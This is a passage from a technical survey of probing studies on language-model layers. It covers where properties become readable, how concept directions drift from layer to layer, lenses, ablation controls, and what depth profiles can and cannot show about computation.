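In the middle layers of Pythia and Qwen, a single direction accounts for at least half of the variance in residual stream activations. Probes can still read inflection easily in these layers, so they can find a property in directions that contribute very little to the variance.

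The difference between lemma and inflection develops during training. In checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, accuracy on lemma peaked early and then slowly declined, while accuracy on inflection stayed high.

### Early features that return late

Rizwan and colleagues found that accuracy on the input token's identity fell toward the middle of the network, partly recovered and fell again near the end, rather than declining steadily. Li and Subramani saw a middle dip with partial recovery in the attention outputs, but word identity stayed more readable in the residual stream.

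The two studies measure slightly different things. Li and Subramani's probe has to group "walk" and "walked" together. Rizwan and colleagues' probe has to identify the exact token, so it maps the snapshot to a new vector and picks the token whose input embedding points in the most similar direction. The studies also use different models, so the lemma result doesn't rule out a late recovery of the token itself.

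Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found a similar return with a different method. They ran 26,074 exam questions from the MMLU and MMLU-Pro benchmarks through Pythia-12B, which has 36 blocks, and saved the last token's residual stream vector at each layer. They then trained sparse autoencoders on selected layers. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each vector from a few of them. Training uses no labels, so this is not a probe for a chosen property.

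Features from layers 0 and 2 were strongly active near the input, faded in the intermediate layers and partly returned near the output. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near those layers, while features from layer 30 stayed active over a wider range of upper layers. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the network temporarily hides early word-related directions and restores them for the final prediction.

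The evidence for this explanation is limited. The dictionary had 512 features and used only one per vector, so it describes each 5,120-number vector coarsely. The method also picks the feature with the largest response even when none fits well, so an active feature at a distant layer doesn't prove that its original concept is present.

The returning features may also describe a different word. A snapshot near the output has to represent the next token, so directions that encode the current word at layer 0 could respond to the next word at layer 36. Rizwan and colleagues' probes avoid this ambiguity because their labels are the input tokens. Rizwan and colleagues also found that the input token became less readable again near the end, where Sawmya and colleagues saw the clearest return, so the two results may have different causes.

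### Fifty-eight properties of words

Tikhomirova and Wulff looked for 58 properties of words that psychologists measure, mostly by asking people for ratings. These include how often a word occurs, how concrete it is, how pleasant it is, and how strongly people associate it with sight, smell or movement. They used five encoders and five decoders with 24 to 64 layers, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B.

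They obtained each word's vector in three ways:

- **Isolated:** the word alone.
- **Template:** the word in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- **Averaged:** the mean of the word's vectors in 50 sentences from web text.

Putting the word in context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and median R-squared by 0.106, and helped for every property. Averaging did better than the template, though Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that the difference justifies running the model on 50 sentences per word.

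The template is the same for all words, so it contains no information about any particular word. If it makes a word's properties easier to read, the model must process the word differently when a sentence surrounds it. The 50 sentences can also add information about the word, because they show how people use it.

The apparent location of a property also depended on the method, with a later peak when words were isolated. With context, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak through large parts of the network, so the peak layer is a poor guide to where the property is readable. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that changing the method could matter as much as changing the model.

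The properties still came in a similar order across models. Frequency and other measures of word use had an earlier center of mass, while concreteness, pleasantness and social meaning came later. Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the properties by center of mass in each model and correlated the rankings between models. With averaged vectors, every pair of models correlated above 0.30, and some pairs with the same architecture exceeded 0.70. The correlations persisted when they removed frequency and the diversity of contexts, which come from text statistics rather than people's judgments.

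A correlation of 0.30 is fairly weak, and some of the agreement may come from overlap between properties. For example, people learn common words earlier and recognize them faster, so age of acquisition and recognition speed partly measure word frequency. The data support a general tendency better than a fixed sequence of 58 steps.

The final layer was never the best by selectivity. In decoders, the last fifth of the layers contained the best layer in only 0.86% of cases by selectivity and 0.52% by R-squared. This result doesn't depend on how the score treats shuffled labels, unlike the corresponding result for encoders. Qwen3-32B's curves had narrow peaks in the middle layers, while RoBERTa-Large's had a broad plateau.

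### Whether a passage answers a query

Whether a passage is relevant to a search query depends on more than any single word. A model has to understand the query and check whether the passage answers it. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) probed for relevance in six instruction-tuned models with four to nine billion parameters.

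Bernardelle and colleagues' main English dataset, TREC DL20, contains 54 queries and 11,386 query–passage pairs that people graded from 0 to 3. They gave the model a query and a passage and asked for a grade. They recorded the residual stream at every layer at the last prompt token, just before the model began its answer, and trained logistic probes to predict the human grades. They split the data by query.

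They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.5.

Relevance was hardest to read in the early layers and usually easiest in the middle-to-late or late ones. The best layers for individual queries were also mostly in the second half of the network. The early layers gave weaker results partly because the probes read the last prompt token, which is the same for every pair, so its embedding contains nothing about the query or the passage.

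The peak was fairly broad. With any grade above 0 counted as relevant, the layer that Bernardelle and colleagues chose using validation data had a test kappa at most 0.014 below that of the best layer.

They also compared the probes with the grades the models wrote in their answers. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how many pairs each model called relevant. People called 32% of the pairs relevant.

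| Model | Kappa, probe | Kappa, written grade | Pairs called relevant in writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.354 | 0.381 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.344 | 0.321 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.364 | 0.306 | 62 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.379 | 0.241 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.346 | 0.185 | 77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.331 | 0.193 | 77 |

The probe beat the written grade in five of the six models. Bernardelle and colleagues infer that a model can encode relevance information that doesn't appear in its answer. But the written grades were worst in the models that labelled far too many passages relevant. A probe learns the right proportion of relevant passages from its human-labelled training data, and the models' answers had no such correction, so some of the probe's advantage may come from a better threshold. Under a stricter definition that counted only grades 2 and 3 as relevant, the written grades beat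 the probes in all three Qwen models.

For the multilingual test, Bernardelle and colleagues used 250 queries in each of seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. The queries and passages were originally written in each language rather than translated. Probes trained on one language partly worked on others, so the signal is partly shared between languages, but they did worse than probes trained on the test language.

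### Middle layers against the last layer

Many applications use a model's last layer to turn a text into a vector. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 tasks from the MTEB benchmark, which covers jobs such as classifying texts, grouping them by topic and reordering search results. Some of these tasks train a linear classifier on the vectors, but others compare the vectors directly, so the scores measure more than linear readability. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

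In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Skean and colleagues propose two reasons. The last layer specializes in the training objective, such as predicting the next token, and middle layers strike a better balance between keeping useful information and discarding noise. They measure this balance partly with an entropy that, like InfoRidge's, comes from the eigenvalues of a table. Here the table holds the dot products between a prompt's token vectors. If p(1), p(2) and so on are the eigenvalues' shares of their sum, the usual version of the entropy is

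S = −sum of p(i) × log p(i)

Four equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17, because the vectors lie almost along one direction. Low entropy therefore means the model has compressed the prompt into few directions.

In models that predict the next token, entropy dropped clearly in the middle layers, while BERT changed less. Image models trained to predict an image piece by piece also had a bottleneck in the middle. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not the type of data, causes the compression. Llama-3.1-8B is a possible exception. In Li and Subramani's table, its middle layer needs 240 components to explain half of the variance, compared with one in Pythia. However, that table measures variation among words from many sentences rather than among the tokens of one prompt.

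Rizwan and colleagues also used MTEB but got a different result in the middle layers. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text embeddings. On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose at first, stalled or fell at about 40% to 60% of the depth, and recovered near the top. Skean and colleagues place the strongest representations in that same middle region. Scores usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always at the final one.

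The same weakness appeared in a test of meaning against wording. Each item has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the anchor's words but means something else. A layer passes an item if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With averaged token vectors, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. Models with and without instruction tuning behaved alike until about the middle layers, then the instruction-tuned versions improved faster. Instruction tuning therefore seems to change mainly how the later layers handle meaning.

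Differences in models and tasks may explain part of the conflict. Skean and colleagues' average includes classification, grouping texts and reordering search results. Rizwan and colleagues found no dip in the middle layers for the last two, but they did find one for classification, so the mix of tasks can't be the whole explanation.

Compression doesn't fully explain the dip either, since a similar one appeared in an embedding model whose entropy stayed roughly constant across layers. The two studies agree only that the final layer is often not the best. This is also the safest conclusion from Skean and colleagues' results, since the location of the best layer varies more.

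### Whether deeper models add stages or stretch them

If a 24-block model goes through the same steps as a 12-block model, a property should appear at about the same relative depth in both. Tenney and colleagues found that the important layers for each task had roughly the same relative position in BERT-base and BERT-large, which they called a "stretching effect".

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested the idea without choosing any properties. They took two separately trained models, Qwen2.5-1.5B with 28 blocks and Qwen2.5-14B with 48, and fitted linear maps from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one. The error of a map f from layer m to layer l is

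‖h_large(l) − f(h_small(m))‖ / ‖h_large(l)‖

Layers at the same relative depth in the smaller and larger models matched best. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. If it added new stages at the end instead, its last layers would be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

The result supports using relative depth, but it doesn't rule out new computation. The error measures how much of a vector's length the map gets wrong, so a few large directions can dominate it. In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one direction accounts for at least half of the variance. If the 14B model has a similar direction, a map could have a low error because it predicts that direction well, even if it misses small directions that contain something new. A probe could find a property in those small directions, as Li and Subramani's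 probes did with inflection.

Csordás and colleagues also examined how the blocks of Llama 3.1 70B change the residual stream, using ten math problems. Relative to the stream's norm, each block's update was fairly large in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Through most of the first half, the updates tended to point against the existing stream, which suggests that the blocks were erasing information. From the point where the updates shrank, they pointed along the stream, which suggests that the blocks were strengthening what was there.

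The logit lens began to agree with the model's final prediction at about the same depth. Skipping a second-half block at earlier tokens also had little effect on the predictions for later tokens. Most second-half blocks therefore seem to refine the prediction of the next word at their own position. This would help explain why properties of the input become harder to read in the last layers, as the stream increasingly holds information about the output.

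Csordás and colleagues found that large models did not use more layers for harder problems. They computed an average layer, weighted by how strongly each layer affected later computation, with 20 examples per difficulty level. This average stayed about the same for harder math problems and for questions that needed more reasoning steps. Small models that they trained from scratch on math problems did use deeper layers for later steps, so the fixed depth in the large models is not an unavoidable feature of transformers.

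Stretching is also only approximate across model families. Tikhomirova and Wulff's rankings have a correlation of 0.30, much lower than we would expect if every model followed the same schedule. Relative depth is a reasonable way to line up two sizes of the same model, but a layer 60% of the way through Llama may not match one 60% of the way through Gemma.

### Why "syntax early, meaning late" is too simple

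Across model families, word identity is highly readable near the input and becomes less readable toward the output. Many properties of meaning also become less readable in the final layers, although relevance can stay readable until late in the network. Results for the middle layers are less consistent. Scores for places and dates rise through the first half of the network and then level off, while Rizwan and colleagues' scores for sentence meaning dip in the middle layers.

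Averaging over a dataset can also make tasks appear to be solved in an order that no single example follows. Suppose a model solves easy examples at layer 2 and hard ones at layer 10, whatever the task. A grammar dataset with 80% easy examples has an average layer of 3.6, and a meaning dataset with 20% easy examples has an average of 8.4. The grammar task appears to come first only because its dataset is easier. This is a realistic concern for BERT, whose embeddings alone gave the correct part of speech for 89% of words.

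The order can reverse in individual sentences, with information about who did what to whom changing a simpler decision about the type of a name. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", Tenney and colleagues' classifiers first labelled "Toronto" as a place. After higher layers had settled its semantic role as the thing that someone "smoked", the classifiers relabelled it as an organization, the sports team.

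The amount of context a property needs often predicts the depth at which it becomes readable better than whether it concerns grammar or meaning. A word's identity is readable from the start, whereas relevance requires the query, the passage and the instructions. Inflection is often visible in the word itself, which may be why it is also readable from the start. But context can't be the full explanation, because Tikhomirova and Wulff found that frequency tends to become readable earlier than pleasantness, although both are properties of a single word.

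## Whether a concept keeps the same direction from layer to layer

Two layers can have equal probe scores even if their probes read different directions. Suppose a block erases a property's signal from the first coordinate and writes it to the second. Probes trained separately before and after the block score equally well, so the depth profile stays flat, but the probe trained before the block fails when applied after it. Equal scores therefore don't show that a probe can be reused at another layer, or that a concept has one direction in the whole network.

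### Cosine similarity and transfer

The usual way to compare two probe directions is their cosine similarity:

cos(w, v) = w·v / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two probe directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the invented example with four cities, the probe direction is (1, 0) at layer 1 and (1, 3) at layer 2, so the cosine is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

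Cross-layer transfer is a more direct test. The researcher trains a probe at one layer and tests it on snapshots from another without refitting. The layer 1 probe labels three of the four cities correctly at layer 2, where a new probe gets all four right. The layer 2 probe gets only two right at layer 1, because both capitals fall below its threshold of 5. Some such failures come from the threshold rather than the direction, for instance because snapshots get longer with depth. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it helps separate the two causes.

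Probes fitted at two layers can have a low cosine similarity even when each transfers to the other layer. Suppose two coordinates both encode a property, but the second is noisy at layer 10 and the first is noisy at layer 11. The two probes will rely on different coordinates and have a low cosine similarity, yet each may still work fairly well at the other layer. The difference of class means is less sensitive to such noise, and the studies below mostly use it.

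The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√d. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, even though the two directions are more than 70 degrees apart.

Small turns between neighboring layers can add up. If the directions in neighboring layers have a cosine of 0.9 and each turn is independent of the earlier ones, the cosine with the starting direction is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and falls to about 0.35 after ten steps. If every turn, about 26 degrees, went the same way in one plane, the direction would pass perpendicular to the starting one during the fourth step. If the turns canceled out, the direction could end where it began. Researchers therefore have to measure the cosine between distant layers separately, because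 the cosines between neighbors don't determine it.

### Mathematical concepts

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) measured this drift for mathematical concepts such as "group", "metric space" and "induction". A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. A concept's vector at a given layer is the average last-token snapshot over its texts, minus the average over all concepts. Gangloff computed these vectors in four models, including 7B and 32B versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

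AUROC for separating a concept's texts from all others rose over the first quarter of the network, then stayed between 0.72 and 0.79 until the second-to-last layer. The layer with the highest AUROC varied with the sample of texts. When Gangloff repeated the measurement on 30 random halves of the texts, the highest AUROC in the 32B model was at layer 24 in ten cases and layer 60 in the other twenty.

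A concept's direction kept changing across the layers of this plateau. Its vectors at neighboring layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers, consistent with the calculation above.

Gangloff then built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts picked at random from the whole collection. Their vectors drifted at the same rate, so the drift is a property of the residual stream, not of mathematical concepts. A cosine of 0.9 between neighboring layers is therefore poor evidence that the model is tracking a concept, since the average of any fixed set of texts gives the same cosine. Random texts are a much stricter baseline here than random directions.

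The similarities between concepts changed far less from layer to layer than the concepts' own directions did. Gangloff listed the similarities between all pairs of concepts at each layer, and the lists from different layers on the plateau had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. This can happen if the vectors rotate together, which changes their directions but not the angles between them.

To test this, Gangloff fitted one linear map between two layers using 75% of the concepts, and required the map to preserve lengths and angles among the concept vectors. The table shows how well the map predicted the vectors of the remaining 25%, compared with reusing each concept's vector from the earlier layer. The ranges cover the four models.

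| Distance between layers | Cosine, earlier vector reused | Cosine, after the shared map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| 4 layers | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.91 |

If the direction turned independently at each layer, its cosine with the original would be 0.57 to 0.85 after four layers, close to the measured range for reused vectors. Most of the turning is common to all concepts, since a map fitted on some concepts corrects much of the turning for the others. A researcher could use such a map to convert a probe direction from one layer to another, although a high cosine would not guarantee that the probe scores well there.

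The cosines between layers also formed three bands, with boundaries near 25% and 70% of the depth in all four models. Directions were more alike within a band than across a boundary. The first boundary is about where AUROC stops rising, but the second is in the middle of the plateau, so a plot of AUROC against depth doesn't show it.

Gangloff notes that the vectors at every layer come from the same texts, so chance peculiarities of those texts carry over between layers. This can make the relations look more stable, and the shared map more successful, than they are. Gangloff also notes that the vectors are noisy. In the middle layers, estimates from two halves of a concept's texts had a cosine of only about 0.70. A stricter test would use one half of the texts at the first layer and the other half at the second, then correct for the noise.

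Shared vocabulary may also explain much of the stability in these relations, because every layer could be encoding which texts share words. A classifier using word statistics separated the concepts with an AUROC of 0.98, higher than any layer of any model. Word statistics also accounted for the main pattern in the similarities between concepts, which is that closely related definitions have similar vectors.

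The cosine between two vectors also depends on which average is subtracted. When Gangloff subtracted the average for a single set of unrelated or general texts, the vectors for two different concepts had an average cosine of 0.68 to 0.84, because they shared a large component. Subtracting the average over all concepts reduced this to about zero. A high cosine between layers could likewise come from a shared component that has little to do with the concept.

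### Several directions for one concept in the same layer

One label can correspond to several directions even within a layer. Gangloff tested whether a concept vector could be used to identify examples of a structure, such as the integers as an example of a group. At the last token of the object's name, the vector's AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.52, which is about chance. Gangloff then built a second vector from yes-or-no questions by subtracting the average activation for non-examples from the average for examples. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.89 on objects not used to build it. Both vectors are differences of averages for the same concept, but they come from different texts and token positions.

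Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found a sharper split. They built directions for risk-taking with nine methods in four chat models. Some directions came from the models' own choices in games where players flip cards or pump up a balloon for a growing reward. Others came from descriptions of risk-loving people or from broad personality profiles. The researchers added each direction to the residual stream and measured the models' game choices and questionnaire answers.

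Directions from the models' own choices changed behavior in all 16 tests but had weak effects on the questionnaires. Directions from the descriptions and profiles changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but behavior in none of 40. The two kinds were nearly perpendicular, and removing their shared component from each direction left 92% to 102% of its effect.

Kocielnik and colleagues computed these cosines within each layer and then averaged them, so drift between layers can't explain the angles. A low cosine between two layers may therefore come from a change in the texts, token position or method, if any of those changed along with the layer. Gangloff kept all three fixed, so the drift in that study does come from the change of layer.

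### Zones and maps of a changing direction

James Henry, an independent researcher, is the sole author of two papers on how concept directions change with depth. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) covers seven concepts, such as negation and credibility, in 35 models. For each concept, it uses 250 pairs of texts, one expressing the concept and one not, and measures how far apart the two classes are at each layer:

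separation = ‖difference of class means‖ / √(average total variance within a class)

This curve often has several peaks. Henry cuts the network at the lowest point between neighboring peaks and calls each segment a concept allocation zone. On average, a concept has 2.2 zones per model. The zones cover every layer, so being in a zone doesn't distinguish a layer from the others. For the concept of causation in GPT-2 XL, one zone spans all 48 layers.

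When a concept had both a shallow and a deep peak, the directions at the two peaks had an average cosine of 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Henry suggests that the two peaks may be separate representations but accepts that one gradually turning direction could give the same result. If the cosine between adjacent layers were 0.9 and the drift compounded, the cosine would be 0.39 for peaks nine layers apart and 0.12 for peaks 20 layers apart, so ordinary drift is enough to produce such values.

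Henry had published seven predictions before running the full analysis. Three failed, and the results for the other four were inconclusive. One failed prediction was that directions at the shallow peaks would be closer than those at the deep peaks to the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" for credibility. The cosine similarity was about 0.02 at both.

The second paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), follows the direction through each zone, using 17 concepts and 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each map records the difference of class means at every layer of one zone. The cosine between the directions at a zone's first and last layers averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 combinations of model and concept.

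Sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of this. In seven models, Henry estimated the direction at a peak layer from two halves of the data, and the estimates agreed at 0.97. Estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier because the classes are less separate there, but he didn't measure by how much. The average also depends on where the zones begin and end, since a direction has fewer layers in which to turn in a narrow zone.

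Henry's main claim was that a direction turns while a concept forms and then settles. To measure this, he compared the direction at a zone's last layer with the direction one layer later. The average cosine over 1,091 maps was 0.906, but this overstates stability because 45.2% of the maps end at the model's last layer. Those maps have no later layer to compare, so the calculation compares the last layer with itself and gives exactly 1.

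For the other 598 maps, the average was 0.828. This is lower than the 0.88 to 0.90 that Gangloff found between ordinary neighboring layers, although the models and concepts differ. The average also covers only a single step, and Henry didn't test whether the direction at the end of a zone lasts to the output.

### What the ablations support

Henry also tested the directions by ablation, which means removing them from the residual stream. If u is the direction scaled to length one, the edited snapshot is

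h′ = h − (h·u) u

The result has no component along u and is otherwise unchanged. Henry then measured the remaining separation between the two classes at the last layer. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%, so the separation depends on the chosen direction. The ratio between these percentages is less informative, because a random direction overlaps less with any given direction in a wider model.

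The next comparison was about location. Henry removed each zone's final direction at the layer just after the zone and compared the effect with removing the peak direction at the peak. The later layer gave the larger reduction in 341 of 493 cases. But it is also closer to the last layer, where he measured the result, so the model has fewer blocks left in which to rebuild the separation. He therefore ran controls at other layers:

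| Alternative to the layer after each zone | Cases where the layer after the zone did better |
|---|---|
| Peak layer of each zone | 341 of 493 (69.2%) |
| One layer, matched in depth to the shallowest zone only | 361 of 382 (94.5%) |
| One layer of similar depth for each zone | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |
| Random windows of the same width, 13 models | 169 of 221 (76.5%) |

The 94.5% comes from an unfair comparison between removing directions at several layers, some of them deep, and removing one direction at a shallow layer. When the number and depth of the layers match, the advantage is indistinguishable from chance. In the August 2026 revision, Henry withdrew the earlier claim and concluded that the benefit comes from depth, not settling. This control is also imperfect, because in most cases at least one of the matched layers had to come from inside a zone.

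*Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026), a blog post from September, describes a follow-up ablation study in which the layer after the zone did better than the peak in 304 of 442 cases. The post presents this as evidence that the exact layer matters, but doesn't mention the depth-matched control. The result is also not a replication, since Henry explains in the maps paper that the 442 cases come from the same run as the 493. The follow-up's other main finding was that removing directions in zones with barely visible peaks reduced separation almost as much as in zones with prominent peaks, so the height of a peak is a poor measure of how much the separation depends on that zone.

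Probes can easily read concepts in Gemma-2-2B, but the signal is spread over too many directions for one estimated vector to capture. Probes trained on half of the data separated the classes in the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999. Yet when the difference of class means was computed separately on each half, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.62 to 0.90. Removing one such direction left the probe score unchanged at about 0.95, while the same edit in GPT-2 lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64.

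### Lenses as maps between layers

The lenses introduced earlier offer another way to compare directions at different depths. They share one formula, in which A and b map a snapshot into the format of the last layer:

scores = W_U · norm(A h(l) + b)

They differ in how they choose the matrix A and the offset b:

| Lens | Map to the last layer | When it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None: A leaves the snapshot unchanged and b is zero | Directions already have their final meaning at layer l |
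| Tuned lens | A and b fitted to reproduce the model's final predictions | One correction per layer suits most texts |
| Jacobian lens | A is the average effect of small changes at layer l, and b is zero | Small changes have similar effects in different texts |

Gangloff's shared map is similar to these, except that it connects any two layers and comes from concept vectors instead of predictions.

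The Jacobian lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. If raising coordinate 3 at layer l by 0.01 raises coordinate 7 at the last layer by 0.02, the entry for that pair of coordinates is 2. The lens averages these tables over many texts. It also averages over pairs of token positions, because a change at one token can affect the last layer at that token and at every later one.

The same table can map a direction back to an earlier layer. Gangloff started from the output direction for a token, such as "ring", and used the lens to find the direction at an earlier layer that most raises the token's score. This direction, called the token's writing vector, may differ from the concept vector, which separates texts about rings from other texts.

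For mathematical concepts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. At the middle layers Gangloff used for this test, the median cosine was 0.02 in the 7B model and 0.01 in the 32B model, about the size expected from unrelated directions. For 48 emotions, the average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09, still small but several times larger.

Gangloff checked how often a concept vector was closer to the writing vector of its own name than to those of 11 other concepts. For mathematical concepts with single-token names, this happened 14% of the time at layer 20 of the 64-layer model, 27% at layer 40 and 82% at layer 60, compared with 8% expected by chance. There were only 15 such concepts, but those with multi-token names showed the same late rise. Concept vectors therefore seem to turn toward the output format mainly near the end of the network.

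Lenses are less suited to concepts without an obvious word, so Henry uses pairs of texts instead. Henry's examples of such concepts are credibility and moral valence.

### Neurons that write in a nearly fixed basis

Research at Anthropic seems at first to contradict this drift. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to study what individual feedforward neurons add to the residual stream, and also moved neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and concluded that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis. For example, a vector that promotes the name "John" when a neuron adds it at one layer would promote much the same thing at most others.

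A neuron always adds the same output vector, scaled by its activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A concept direction summarizes everything that differs between two groups of texts at a given layer, so it can change from layer to layer even if no vector changes its meaning.

Let D(l) be the difference between the two class means after block l, and let Δ be the difference between the average updates that the next block adds to each class. Then

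D(l+1) = D(l) + Δ

In the four-city example, D is (1, 0) at layer 1 and the second block's Δ is (0, 3), so D becomes (1, 3). This turns the direction by 72 degrees but leaves the first coordinate unchanged. Ordinary drift requires a much smaller Δ. If Δ is perpendicular to D and about half as long, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.9.

The shared map is also consistent with this explanation. The same neurons and attention heads process every text, so a block may respond similarly to the differences behind many concepts. If that response is roughly linear, Δ is about M·D(l), with one matrix M for all concepts, and the same map changes the direction of all their vectors. Each neuron can contribute to M even though its output vector is fixed.

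The two findings can therefore both hold, but additions alone may not explain all the drift. With a cosine of 0.9 per layer, D would grow by 11% per block if each block only added something perpendicular to the old signal. If D grows more slowly, the blocks must also be canceling some of the old signal. For example, if D grew by 4.5% per block, as snapshots do in GPT-2 XL, each block would leave 0.9 × 1.045, or about 94%, of the signal along the previous direction.

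A transfer experiment could show how much of the drift comes from each source by measuring the distance between the class means at layer 20 along a direction taken from layer 10. If later blocks only add perpendicular signals, that distance stays the same, although other variation may grow and make the classes harder to separate. If those blocks cancel or move the old signal, the distance shrinks. Reading the layer 10 vector through each layer's Jacobian lens would then test whether its meaning had changed. Retraining can still help even if the basis is fixed, because a probe trained at layer 20 can use signals that did not exist at layer 10.

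## Whether the layer where a property is readable also computes or uses it

The onset and peak of a depth profile do not establish where the model computes the property or where it uses it. Those are separate claims that need other experiments.

### Four layers that can all differ

A hypothetical 16-block model answers prompts such as "Are Oslo and Bergen in the same country? Answer:". The property is whether the two cities share a country. The answer is "yes" for half of the prompts, and the probe reads the snapshot at the last token.

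| Block | What it does | Probe accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Compares the two countries at the second city's token | 50% |
| 7 | Copies the result to the last token in some prompts | 72% |
| 10 | Copies the result to the last token in all prompts | 97% |
| 13 | Turns the result into a higher score for "yes" or "no" | 96% |

The model computes the property in block 4 and uses it in block 13. The onset layer is 7 at a threshold of 70%, and the peak layer is 10. A second set of probes at the second city's token would find block 4. No probe would single out block 13, because using a property doesn't necessarily change how readable it is. Real models can also spread both steps over several blocks, so there may be no single layer to find.

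### A language with a known grammar

Researchers seldom know how many steps a prediction takes, so they can't check a depth profile against the right answer. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial language. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, more rules replace those, and the third round produces the tokens. Each level has eight possible symbols. The model receives every token except the last, which it must predict, and never receives the hidden symbols.

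In the simpler version, every rule produces three symbols, so all sentences have 27 tokens and the same tree. Only 128 of the 512 possible triples are allowed, so the first two tokens of the last triple rule out most candidates for the third. The next level of rules narrows the choice further, because the hidden symbol behind the last triple must fit with the symbols behind the two triples before it. Parley calculated the lowest loss a model can reach using one, two or all three levels of rules.

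Parley then trained a transformer with three blocks, one per level, and fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict the missing token from the snapshot at the last visible position. After layer k, the probe reached the lowest loss possible with k levels of rules. In this model, each improvement therefore becomes readable at the layer that matches the number of steps the grammar requires. This is strong evidence about how much of the grammar each layer reflects, but weaker evidence about the procedure the model uses, since a different procedure with the same loss would give the same curve.

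In the harder version, rules produce two or three symbols with equal probability. There are 1,872 possible trees, and three neighboring tokens can match a rule's output by chance. The best possible method, the inside–outside algorithm, first works up from the tokens, calculating how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of text. It then works back down the tree to the missing token, using the rest of the sentence to discard false matches.

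Parley trained models with 6 and 12 blocks on these varied sentences and tested them on sentences from the 27-token tree. One probe predicted the hidden symbol behind the first nine tokens from the residual stream at the ninth token. Its accuracy leveled off by about the middle layer in both models, so the same symbol took roughly twice as many layers in the deeper one. The loss of the last-token probe kept falling through the second half of the network. When a model has more blocks than the task needs, the layer number therefore doesn't correspond to the number of steps completed.

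The deeper models differ from the three-block model in training data as well as depth, because they learned from varied trees. Parley couldn't separate the two effects by training three-block models on the varied trees, because none of them reached the lowest loss, even with wider layers. Parley also didn't intervene on the activations, so the evidence that the models use the hidden symbols is indirect. During training, each symbol became readable at the stage when the loss fell to a level that requires that symbol.

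### Probing what a block adds

To find which block wrote a property, researchers can probe each block's update, h(l+1) − h(l), instead of the residual stream's state at a layer. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used such probes to look for abstract rules in Qwen3-8B-Base.

Zhang and colleagues use rules that are patterns of repetition, such as ABBA, which gives "cat dog dog cat" with one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" with another. Each prompt contains two full examples of a rule and the first three words of a third. They trained a probe on the updates for one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so it couldn't succeed by recognizing words. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. A separate probe for the last visible word did worse at about the same depth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that middle layers turn information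 about particular words into rules that hold across vocabularies.

The probe set was small, with six rules and 20 prompts per rule in each vocabulary, while each update has thousands of numbers. The prompts also reveal part of the answer. Two of the six rules begin with AAB, two with ABA and two with ABB, so a probe that detects only the pattern of the last three words gets half of the prompts right without using the two full examples. Random guessing would get 16.7% right.

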